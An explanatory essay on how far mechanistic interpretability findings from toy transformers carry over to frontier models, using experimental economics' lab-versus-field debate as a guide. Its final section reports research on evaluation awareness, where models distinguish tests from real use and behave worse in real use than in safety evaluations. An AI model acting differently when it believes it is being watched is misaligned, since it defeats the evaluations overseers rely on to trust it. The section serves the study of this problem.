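# How Far Interpretability Findings from Toy Models Transfer to Frontier Models

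## Toy models, frontier models and what a mechanistic finding claims

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers that turn an input into an output. Developers choose the layout and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers, and nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

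Much of the most detailed knowledge in interpretability comes from toy models, which are very small networks that researchers train on one artificial task so that they can study the workings completely. One such task is adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The systems that most need explaining are frontier models, the most capable models from the leading laboratories at a given time. Whether a finding transfers from a toy model to a frontier model depends partly on what researchers claim to have found in the toy model, and understanding that claim requires some knowledge of how these networks work.

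### How a transformer works

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, and so are most of the toy models in this field. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything after that as a running sum. Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes that vector as input and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth equals the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

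Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head computes a set of weights A_ij that fix how much it takes from each position j up to that point, and it adds this to the stream:

```
h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j
```

Here x_j is the stream at position j. The learned matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head extracts from that vector and where in the receiving vector it adds the result. The formula separates which positions a head attends to from what information it moves, so researchers can study the two separately. The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position independently and passes the vector through a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the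 network converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The basic training task is to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Laboratories add further rounds of training to make a useful assistant, but most of the network's internal mechanisms form in this first stage.

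Very small transformers are simple enough to write out in full. Elhage and colleagues start with one that has no layers. It only multiplies two matrices, and at best it reproduces how often one token follows another, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". In a model with one attention layer, an earlier token can also change the odds of what follows the current one. They expand this model's matrix product into a sum with one term for each path from input to output, then turn the terms into tables that show how tokens change these odds. GPT-3, the large model they had in mind for comparison, has 96 layers with MLPs throughout and far too many paths for anyone to list.

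### Features, circuits and how to test for them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the text being in French or the sentence being about a landmark. Early researchers looked for features in single neurons and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now commonly work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out a computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, reports that people usually look for a circuit by picking a task, drawing the network as a graph with attention heads and MLP layers as its nodes, and searching for the part of the graph that performs the task.

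Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know where in the network the answer comes from. One approach is a linear probe. The researcher collects activations from many sentences about landmarks, labels each sentence with the right city, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that correlates with the city, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses.

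Activation patching tests the causal claim. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) work through this same example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that activation affects which city the model names. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the effect cannot come from the sentence's language or grammar. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would test the effect of language instead.

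Ablation is an older, blunter test in which the researcher removes a part of the model by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Ablating a part can spoil the answer for many reasons, since the same activations also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a location. Patching lets the researcher choose which of these properties to vary.

The direction of a patch also matters. Researchers copy activations from a clean run, in which the model behaves as usual, into a corrupted one to find which parts are sufficient to restore the behaviour. They copy from the corrupted run into the clean one to find which parts are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that the answers can differ. If the output needs both part A and part B, restoring either alone does nothing, so the first experiment misses both. If either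 part is enough, breaking one alone does nothing, so the second experiment misses both. Real transformers contain the second arrangement, with backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so an ablation there would make the original part look much less important than it is.

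For these reasons, no single intervention establishes much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search. Even this evidence is limited. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts in the experiment. Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit can match the full network well on average over a task but badly on individual examples.

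A carefully stated mechanistic finding has roughly this form: in this network, on prompts of this kind, these parts carry this information, and the output depends on them. The claim that another network does the same is a separate one, about external validity, and the first experiment doesn't support it, however well the researchers ran it.

### The case for toy models and the case against

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation of a toy model against the truth, because they wrote the network's weights by hand or compiled a known algorithm into them. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a circuit-finding tool that its developers tried on a simple model implementing a known algorithm. Researchers don't know in advance what algorithm a trained toy model uses, but its task is exactly specified and often has so few possible inputs that they can test them all.

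Researchers can also train a toy model many times from different random starting weights to see whether the same mechanism forms, which nobody does with a frontier model. The mechanism can differ between runs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites two models with different starting weights that developed qualitatively different circuits for the same addition task. It also cites a comparison of GPT-2 models, identical except for their random starting weights, in which only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal across the models. Later studies that compared features instead of neurons found much more similarity, so the low figure may partly reflect the choice to compare neurons. Either way, two networks of the same size can differ inside, so a difference between a small network and a large one isn't necessarily an effect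 of size.

The better argument for toy models is that they teach researchers how to understand a network at all, which is useful even if no particular mechanism carries over. In a system small enough to take apart completely, researchers can learn what a full explanation looks like, which methods find it, and which methods produce a convincing but false story. Biologists use fruit flies and mice in much the same way, and Sharkey and colleagues ask what the fruit fly of interpretability should be. In one of their examples, a small transformer trained on addition with wrap-around learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and intuition that fails on such a small network is a poor guide to one with billions of parameters.

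However, the mechanisms people most care about may not exist in small networks. Many capabilities appear only in the largest models, and a toy model cannot contain the mechanism of an ability it lacks. Researchers also simplify toy models in ways that make success more likely. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness of their work. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field that limits itself to toy models, or to selected subtasks in larger ones, may reward methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

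Both sides can be right because they are mostly talking about different things. The first argument justifies using toy models to develop methods and hypotheses. It is not evidence that a frontier model adds or copies the way a toy model does. To establish that, researchers have to look inside the frontier model.

### Four levels of test

"Larger" covers a very wide range. A finding from a toy model may have been tested at any of the levels listed below, and success at one level does not show that the finding holds at higher levels.

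| Test level | Example models | Parameters | Who can look inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Toy model | One-layer transformer for modular addition; two-layer attention-only transformer | Thousands to tens of millions | Anyone |
| 2. Language model under a billion parameters | GPT-2 small | About 124 million | Anyone with an ordinary GPU |
| 3. Larger open-weight model | Llama 3.1 8B, Yi-34B, Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 405B, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 billion to 2.8 trillion | Anyone with enough hardware |
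| 4. Production model of a leading laboratory | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | Undisclosed | The developer and those it admits |

The attention-only transformers of Elhage and colleagues belong at the first level because researchers can take them apart thoroughly, even though the models predict ordinary text rather than solve one artificial task. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes these from fully open models, whose training process is also public, and the difference matters when researchers study how a mechanism formed.

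The third level needs the most care, because when a paper reports that a result holds "at scale", it has usually tested an open model of 1 to 70 billion parameters, which is not a frontier model. Hardware limits explain the upper figure. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains that a laboratory with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and that the engineering becomes much harder beyond that. Just running a model of 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, which is more than a dozen of the 80-gigabyte GPUs the paper describes. The paper presents a shared service built so that outside researchers could run experiments on very large open models without hosting them.

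Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also examined 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 per cent. More capable open models already existed. The count is from 2024 and classifies models by exam score rather than parameter count, so it doesn't give the share of papers at each level today, but it shows how far below the frontier the typical study was.

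Open models have since grown much larger. The largest in the table, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Its benchmark scores are close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. These scores do not measure whether such a model resembles a closed one internally.

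At the fourth level, the strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's capabilities index in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), with Google's Gemini 4 series close behind. Outsiders can only exchange text with these models, so they can't run any of the experiments above, because probing, ablation and patching all need the activations. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that mechanistic interpretability is impossible on a closed model and only sometimes possible on an open-weight one, since some questions also require the training data or code.

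Even official outside evaluators rarely get more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access through an external interface, with no view of weights or activations, as typical of current third-party evaluations. Companies have a reason to withhold activations and gradients. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators could use them to reverse-engineer a model and perhaps recover some of its weights, although companies can reduce the risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. For now, evidence at the fourth level comes almost entirely from the developers' own researchers, and other scientists cannot repeat the experiments on the same model.

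## When laboratory results carry over to real markets: the debate in experimental economics

Experimental economists have argued for decades about whether laboratory results also hold in the markets they want to explain. In a typical experiment, students act as buyers and sellers, or employers and workers, and earn real money that depends on their choices. The experimenter sets the rules and payoffs, controls what each person knows, and randomly assigns people to conditions. This control gives the experiment internal validity but also makes the laboratory unlike most real markets.

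Vernon Smith published an early set of market experiments in 1962. He gave each buyer a private value for an imaginary good and each seller a private cost, then let them call out bids and offers. Within a few trading periods, prices and quantities came close to the point where supply equals demand. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, call this one of the most robust findings in the field. In 2004 List found that prices also tended towards the competitive level outside the laboratory, when he had traders in an actual marketplace bargain face to face without an auctioneer.

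Smith later turned the expectation behind such work into a precept he called parallelism: what holds for people and institutions in a laboratory market also holds in other markets where similar conditions apply. Economists trace the idea to the astronomer Harlow Shapley, who observed that physical laws seem to be the same everywhere. Smith's precept leaves open which conditions have to be similar, and much of the later debate is about that.

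### Levitt and List's challenge

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) doubt that people behave the same way in a laboratory as outside it. They accept that photosynthesis works the same way in both, but people know when someone is watching them. They focus on experiments about social preferences, the economists' term for caring about what other people receive. In the dictator game, for example, one player gets some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but usually more than 60 per cent of players give something, and the average gift is about 20 per cent of the money. Some economists had taken such results as evidence that social preferences matter widely in real economies.

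Levitt and List's model of choice has two parts:

```
U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)
```

Person i chooses an action a. W is the benefit from the money the action brings, and M is its moral cost or benefit. The stakes v affect both parts, but the strength of the social norm against the action, n, and the degree of scrutiny, s, affect only the moral part. If the profitable action is also the selfish one, more scrutiny raises its moral cost and pushes people towards generosity. Because the experimenter can record every choice, people should therefore look more generous in the laboratory than they would in an anonymous market. If a choice has no moral side, such as one between a stock fund and a bond fund, M drops out and this bias disappears. That may be one reason why Smith's result carried over so well.

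Levitt and List support the model with evidence on each way the laboratory differs from the field. Their evidence on scrutiny comes from a British fruit farm where one worker's speed reduced the others' pay. Workers slowed down for their colleagues' sake only when those colleagues could see them. Their evidence on anonymity comes from a dictator game with $10 at stake, in which 46 per cent of players gave at least $3 under normal conditions, but only 16 per cent did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. They acknowledge that two other studies cast doubt on that result.

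Context matters too. Players cooperate at very different rates in the same game depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Subjects also bring context that the experimenter doesn't control. When researchers ran a public goods game among the Orma in Kenya, the players likened it to the *harambee*, a local collection for building a road or a school, and gave generously.

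The evidence on stakes is mixed. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40 to 20 per cent of the money, but another experiment found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. Selection can bias laboratory results in either direction. Student volunteers may be unusually cooperative, while financial markets probably attract people who care more about money. But in Costa Rica, chief executives were more trusting than students when both played the same game.

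Experimenters also restrict what people can do and for how long. In the dictator game, players give little when the rules also let them take up to $10 from the other player. In a real job, workers who received an unexpected gift from their employer worked harder for the first few hours and then no harder than workers who received none, so a one-hour experiment would have shown only the increase.

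Levitt and List allow that laboratory experiments can understate generosity as well as exaggerate it, since people may behave better in front of their children, or on television, than in front of an experimenter. They advise using theory to work out the direction of the bias and, where possible, running field experiments as well.

### The sports-card dealers

Moving from a laboratory to a market changes many things at once, which makes a difference in results hard to interpret. Glenn Harrison and John List suggested a sequence of experiments that changes them more gradually:

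| Type of experiment | Participants | Task | Do they know it is an experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Usually students | Abstract, with imposed rules | Yes |
| Artefactual field | People from the market of interest | The same abstract task | Yes |
| Framed field | People from the market of interest | Includes real goods, stakes or information from the market | Yes |
| Natural field | People from the market of interest | Their ordinary business | No |

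*The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List, 2005) followed this sequence with dealers in collectable sports cards, beginning with a standard laboratory game called gift exchange. A buyer offers a price p between $5 and $80, and the seller then chooses a quality q between 0.1 and 1. The seller earns p − c(q), where the cost c rises with quality, and the buyer earns (80 − p)q. A seller who cares only about money picks the lowest quality whatever the price, and a buyer who foresees this offers $5. The seller then earns $5 and the buyer $7.50. At a price of $30 and a quality of 0.5, the seller would earn $24 and the buyer $25, but the buyer has to trust the seller to respond to the higher price with higher quality.

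Buyers offered $28.40 on average, and dealers supplied higher quality to those who paid more. Many students in earlier experiments had also returned buyers' generosity, so changing the participants from students to professionals made little difference.

Next, List brought real cards into the laboratory. Buyers approached 30 dealers and asked for a particular 1990 baseball card, offering either $20 for one in near-perfect condition (grade 9) or $65 for a perfect one (grade 10). Untrained buyers can't judge the grade by eye, so a dealer could hand over a worse card. List had a professional company grade every card afterwards. He then had buyers make the same two offers on the floor of sports-card shows, to 50 dealers who didn't know they were in an experiment.

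| | $20 offer | $65 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory market: average grade | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Laboratory market: average value of the card | $19.73 | $41.33 |
| Show floor: average grade | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Show floor: average value of the card | about $8 | about $20 |

Higher offers brought better cards in both settings, but each extra dollar bought about 45 cents of additional card value in the laboratory and only 21 cents at the shows.

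On these averages alone, the effect kept its direction in the market but lost about half its size. List then separated local dealers, who did regular business in the area, from visitors, who were unlikely to meet the buyer again. The two groups had behaved alike in the laboratory. On the show floor, local dealers supplied cards about 1.5 grades better for the higher price, while the quality of visitors' cards had no statistically significant relationship to price.

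To test whether local dealers were simply kinder than visiting ones, List repeated the experiment with old tickets to sporting events, which no company graded until June 2003. Before the main grading company announced its plans in April of that year, buyers who offered $30 got no better tickets than those who offered $10, from either group of dealers. After the announcement, local dealers gave better tickets for higher offers, but visiting dealers still did not. This suggests that local dealers were protecting their reputations, since kindness shouldn't depend on whether a buyer can have a ticket graded. List concluded that social preferences were of secondary importance in this market.

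The dealers' promises are consistent with that interpretation. Where grading was available to buyers or soon would be, visiting dealers promised a particular quality in 80 per cent of sales and delivered it in 9 per cent of those. Local dealers made such promises in 32 per cent of sales and kept 47 per cent of them. In the laboratory market, every dealer who promised a grade delivered at least that grade.

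The relationship between price and quality also appeared in the real market, but social preferences, the usual explanation for it in the laboratory, did not account for it there. A researcher who had checked only for the relationship would have taken it as support for the theory of social preferences.

### Camerer's reply

Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at Caltech, wrote a long reply to Levitt and List, which Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) summarise in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. He thought experimenters could change every laboratory feature Levitt and List had identified except the presence of an observer, which ethics rules usually require. For example, they can raise the stakes, recruit professionals and describe the task in realistic terms. He also argued that, for experiments deliberately designed to match a field setting, there was no replicated evidence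 that the results failed to carry over.

Camerer also reanalysed the sports-card data. Al-Ubaydli and List (who was defending his own study) report that Camerer agreed that dealers delivered lower quality on the show floor than in the laboratory. However, he concentrated on the data from the laboratory and field conditions that matched most closely, and used different statistical tests from List's. Some differences then dropped from significant to marginally significant. He also pointed out that dealers returned favours more strongly in some field conditions than in the laboratory.

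Al-Ubaydli and List object that Camerer left out hundreds of observations and chose tests that economists rarely use. The objection to the tests is weak, because an unusual test can still be the right one. The objection to the missing data is stronger, because those data included the ticket sales from before grading, when neither group of dealers returned favours. If reputation is the main motive, dealers should be generous in some field conditions and not in others, so strong generosity in some of them isn't evidence against List's explanation. However, the comparison before grading covers only 60 purchases from 30 dealers.

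More generally, Camerer distinguished a policy view of experiments from a scientific view. On the policy view, an experiment should help forecast what will happen in a particular setting, such as how a new auction rule will affect government revenue. On the scientific view, an experiment should show how behaviour depends on conditions, and it need not forecast any particular market. Camerer interpreted parallelism according to the scientific view. Students trading currencies in a laboratory can behave differently from professional traders, as long as the difference between the two groups is comparable in the laboratory and in the field.

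Levitt and List themselves accept that generalisability may not matter much in a first test of a general theory. But Kessler and Vesterlund think Camerer goes too far. An experimenter who claims to have found a general principle of behaviour is claiming that it applies in other places with similar features. That claim covers the direction of the effect, though not its exact size in a particular market.

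### Why direction carries over more easily than size

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, give a simple framework that makes this distinction precise. They write an outcome Y as a function of everything that affects it:

```
Y = f(X1, X2, ..., XN)
```

In the gift-exchange game, Y might be the seller's quality and X1 the price. The other causes, written together as X\*, include the participants, the rules, the stakes and whether anyone is watching. An experimenter changes X1 from one value, a, to another, b, while holding X\* fixed. The measured effect is

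```
f(b, X*) − f(a, X*)
```

In general this number depends on X\*, so a laboratory and a market can give different answers even if both experiments are perfect. For the answer to be the same, the function has to be separable, meaning that X1 and the other causes contribute independently:

```
Y = φ(X1) + g(X*)
```

The term g(X\*) then cancels when we subtract, and the effect is φ(b) − φ(a) whatever the other causes are. The effect still depends on the values a and b, so raising a wage from $5 to $10 may do more than raising it from $50 to $55. The effect per dollar is the same everywhere only if φ is also linear. Researchers seldom have reason to believe that both conditions hold, and Falk and Heckman stress that field experiments need them as much as laboratory experiments do.

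Kessler and Vesterlund point out that predicting the direction of an effect requires much weaker assumptions than predicting its size. Y has to be monotonic in X1, meaning that raising X1 always pushes Y the same way or leaves it unchanged, and differences in X\* must not reverse that relationship. For example, Y = X1 × X2 isn't separable, because doubling X2 doubles the effect of X1. But as long as X2 stays positive, raising X1 always raises Y. An experimenter who measured the effect at one value of X2 could therefore predict its direction at another value, but not its size. If X2 can turn negative, the direction could be wrong too.

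Kessler and Vesterlund use the winner's curse as an example. Several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, but each has only its own estimate of that value. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high, so a winner that hasn't allowed for this overpays. In early experiments with students, adding bidders raised the seller's revenue and publishing information about the item's value lowered it. Oil executives have more experience and may make the mistake less often, so the size of both effects will probably differ. But Kessler and Vesterlund expect both effects to keep their direction, because more bidders should still mean more people who misunderstand the problem, and public information should still help those who do. Other experiments have found that professionals also make this mistake.

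Kessler and Vesterlund also note that field experimenters don't expect their numbers to carry over either. In one fundraising campaign, announcing that donors had already covered 67 per cent of the goal instead of 10 per cent raised contributions nearly sixfold, but nobody expects the same multiple in every other campaign. They find little or no disagreement between the two camps about whether the direction of an effect carries over. Levitt and List had written in another paper that qualitative laboratory findings probably generalise even where the magnitudes don't.

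This agreement holds only if the other causes don't reverse the effect, and sometimes they do. Laboratory studies have often found that violent films arouse aggression. Al-Ubaydli and List cite a field study by Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna that included an effect the laboratory had left out, which is that people in a cinema have a few hours less in which to be violent. This reduced violence by more than the arousal increased it. The laboratory finding may therefore be correct about arousal and still give the wrong sign for the change in violence on the night a film is showing.

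### How far a result reaches

Al-Ubaydli and List ask how much a researcher should learn about one setting from data on another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raising the sales tax from 10 to 15 per cent increases revenue in a city with an average income of $30,000. She can run the experiment only in four other cities, two with an average income of $20,000 and two with $35,000. In each pair, she raises the tax in one city, chosen at random, and leaves it unchanged in the other. Revenue rises in both cities where she raised the tax.

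The conclusions she can draw depend on what she assumes about income. If she allows no inference beyond her data, the results have zero generalisability and she learns nothing about the city she cares about. If she assumes that the effect changes continuously with income, she has local generalisability and can apply her result to a city with an average income of $35,100. To apply it to the $30,000 city, she needs global generalisability, the assumption that even a large change in the other conditions doesn't change the effect much. In the example, she makes that assumption cautiously and raises her probability that the tax increases revenue there from 0.5 to 0.6.

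Al-Ubaydli and List use this to argue for natural field experiments. A small change to a natural setting usually produces another natural setting, whereas a small change to a laboratory setting produces something still much like a laboratory. A researcher who trusts only local generalisation therefore learns more about real markets from field experiments. Neither kind of experiment is clearly better under global generalisation.

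The argument is sound but incomplete, because natural settings can also differ greatly from one another. Falk and Heckman make this point about the sports-card study. A researcher interested in a third setting, such as a factory, can't tell without a model whether students in a laboratory or dealers at a card show are the better guide. They see no general sense in which one set of conditions is more real than another.

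The choice between laboratory and field evidence mattered in fundraising. Daniel Rondeau and John List tested whether announcing a large gift from a lead donor encourages other people to give. They found little sign of this in the laboratory, but the announcement worked well in a natural field experiment with 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada, an environmental group. Al-Ubaydli and List advise a fundraiser to follow the field result, which seems right for a similar charity writing to similar supporters. The case is also a problem for the view that the direction of a laboratory effect can be trusted. The laboratory effect didn't point the opposite way, but a charity that relied on the laboratory alone would have missed a method that works.

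A series of intermediate experiments can sometimes locate the source of such a disagreement. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study of recreational fishermen, who cooperated little in a fishing version of a game in which laboratory subjects reliably cooperate. The researchers ruled out both the type of person and the laboratory as the reason. When the fishermen played the game in its usual form, they behaved much like other subjects. The difference came from the nature of the task, although the two versions were in theory the same game.

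List (2020), in *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?*, puts the burden on researchers to report what readers need in order to judge how far a result reaches. He lists four things, known as the SANS conditions:

- **Selection:** who took part, and how they compare with the people the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.
- **Attrition:** how many people dropped out, and whether they differed from those who stayed.
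- **Naturalness:** how closely the task, the setting and the time frame resemble those in which people normally make the choice.
- **Scaling:** what might change if many more people received the treatment.

Selection matters even when randomisation is perfect, because randomisation covers only the people who agreed to take part. Robert Slonim and colleagues invited 892 economics students to a laboratory experiment and compared those who came with those who didn't. As Al-Ubaydli and List report, the participants spent less money, worked fewer hours and did volunteer work more often. An experiment on generosity that recruits this way starts with people who aren't typical of those invited.

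### A systematic comparison

Most studies that follow the same people from the laboratory to the field compare one game with one kind of behaviour. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) sorts 26 of these studies by result. Seven found a significant correlation, five found none and fourteen had mixed results. This looks moderately encouraging, but a correlation is easier to publish than the lack of one. When a game fails to predict a behaviour, it is also easy to say that the researcher picked the wrong behaviour.

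Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez therefore tested the same people on many games and behaviours. Participants came in on three days of one week. On the first, they filled in a 20-item questionnaire about past good deeds, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games, most of them with £10 at stake, including versions of the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task and, as they left, met one of five situations the researchers had arranged, each offering a chance to give money or help someone.

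The games did not explain any of these behaviours to a significant extent, in either the arranged situations or the questionnaire. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez limit their conclusion to this family of games and don't treat a single study as final. They say that laboratory experiments in general are useful and necessary.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez asked whether a person who is generous in a game is also generous elsewhere, whereas Kessler and Vesterlund ask whether changing a condition, such as the number of bidders, shifts behaviour in the same direction in the lab and outside it. Scrutiny could affect people's behaviour in the same way in both settings even if no game could predict who will help a stranger. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's poor result therefore counts against using games to measure a person's social preferences, but it is much weaker evidence against experiments that compare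 two conditions.

### Naming the cause

If a game doesn't predict generosity, it may be measuring something else. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what the researcher says it does. According to *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021), the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and he and Thomas Cook separated construct validity from external validity in 1979.

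Findley and colleagues also divide external validity into generalisability, which is whether a result holds in the population the researcher sampled, and transportability, which is whether it holds in a different population. If the sample is some of a university's students, applying the result to all its students requires generalisability, while applying it to card dealers requires transportability, which is usually harder to establish. The team examined more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65 per cent mentioned external validity, but very few discussed it in a section of its own.

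Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that a causal claim needs internal, construct and external validity. They write such a claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the conditions. Internal validity supports only the word "causes". The researcher also needs construct validity, which means being right about what α and β are, and external validity, which means being right about the range of γ.

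They illustrate this with an imaginary experiment on jury service. Researchers in Riverside County, California, send half of the people summoned a standard reminder postcard and the other half a postcard that warns of fines or prison. Turnout is 10 per cent higher in the warned group, and the researchers announce that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. They repeat the experiment in neighbouring Orange County, which is richer, find no effect, and conclude that wealth makes people ignore the warning. But the warning postcard also had more text. If the length of the text raised turnout in Riverside, the original claim was wrong even there, and the researchers are looking for the limits of a cause they have misidentified.

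Al-Ubaydli and List point out that in 2004 Camerer and a co-author described the dictator game as a way to measure pure altruism. By 2011 Camerer was writing that the evidence also fitted a wish to appear well-mannered. People were still giving away about the same share of the money, but the two interpretations lead to different predictions outside the laboratory, because an altruist should give even when nobody is looking, while someone who wants to appear well-mannered may not.

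Harrison and List, who devised the sequence of field experiments, dislike the term "external validity". As Al-Ubaydli and List quote them, whether an experiment is valid depends on the theory a researcher uses to draw conclusions from it. If hair colour has no effect on behaviour in that theory, an experiment that ignores hair colour is valid by that theory's standard. Without some theory, a researcher can't say which of the countless differences between a laboratory and a market matter. An important difference is easy to overlook. In the ticket dealers' case, the shows and the kinds of ticket stayed the same throughout, and a researcher whose theory left out reputation would have had no reason to record whether a company in another city had started grading tickets.

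## Applying the economists' criteria to neural networks

A toy transformer and a frontier model differ in at least as many ways as a university laboratory and a card show. The economists' debate suggests five questions to ask before concluding that a finding from one also holds in the other:

1. Did the researchers show, by intervening inside the toy model, that the mechanism produces the behaviour there (internal validity)?
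2. Does the same thing exist in the larger model, and does it deserve the same name (construct validity)?
3. Does it recur in kind, in size as well, or not at all (external validity)?
4. At which of the four test levels did researchers check it, and did they use natural text or only the toy task again?
5. Did they choose the model and the task because these gave a clean result (selection)?

### Laboratory features and their counterparts

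Interpretability researchers study networks instead of students or card dealers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes each network by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. A frontier model differs from a toy model in all three, so any of them could cause a difference between their mechanisms. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that earlier work on interpretability at scale had not controlled for architecture.

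For neural networks, the counterpart of context is the range of prompts. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, addition problems with one to eight digits in each number. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much its performance depended on them, then compared the rankings. The combinations fell into about five families, but a looser similarity threshold produced only one, so five is not a firm count. But the model's performance also differed across the families, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points when the two numbers swapped places. A researcher who had studied only one-digit sums could easily have described a circuit that works differently on longer ones.

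Experimenters also restrict what people can do, and a toy task restricts a network much more. It may have only a few dozen tokens and one kind of right answer, and the network has nothing else to use its parameters for. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers on artificial proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, because they could keep the rules of proof fixed while randomising the names and adding irrelevant premises. In ordinary language, a change in the circuit might come from vocabulary, grammar or format instead of the mechanism. But a frontier model has to deal with all of these together, and a toy result doesn't show whether it uses the same mechanism.

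Scrutiny has no real counterpart in a toy model, because a toy model has no ordinary use to distinguish from a test. Large models do seem to represent the difference. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. They then tested whether it could distinguish honesty-benchmark questions from real users' messages in six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the probe barely predicted which answers showed such signs. The probe may partly detect style, since benchmark questions don't read like chat messages. But pushing some models'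 activations along the probe's direction made them mention tests more often, which suggests that it also detects something about testing.

Levitt and List expected scrutiny to make people behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's objective did, and correct and incorrect statements shifted the success rate in opposite directions. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, but objects that the company gives neither the size nor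 the direction of the effect. Such effects probably matter little for findings about how a model copies a repeated word, but they could matter a lot for findings about refusal or deception, where the mechanism researchers see in a test may not be the one at work in ordinary use.

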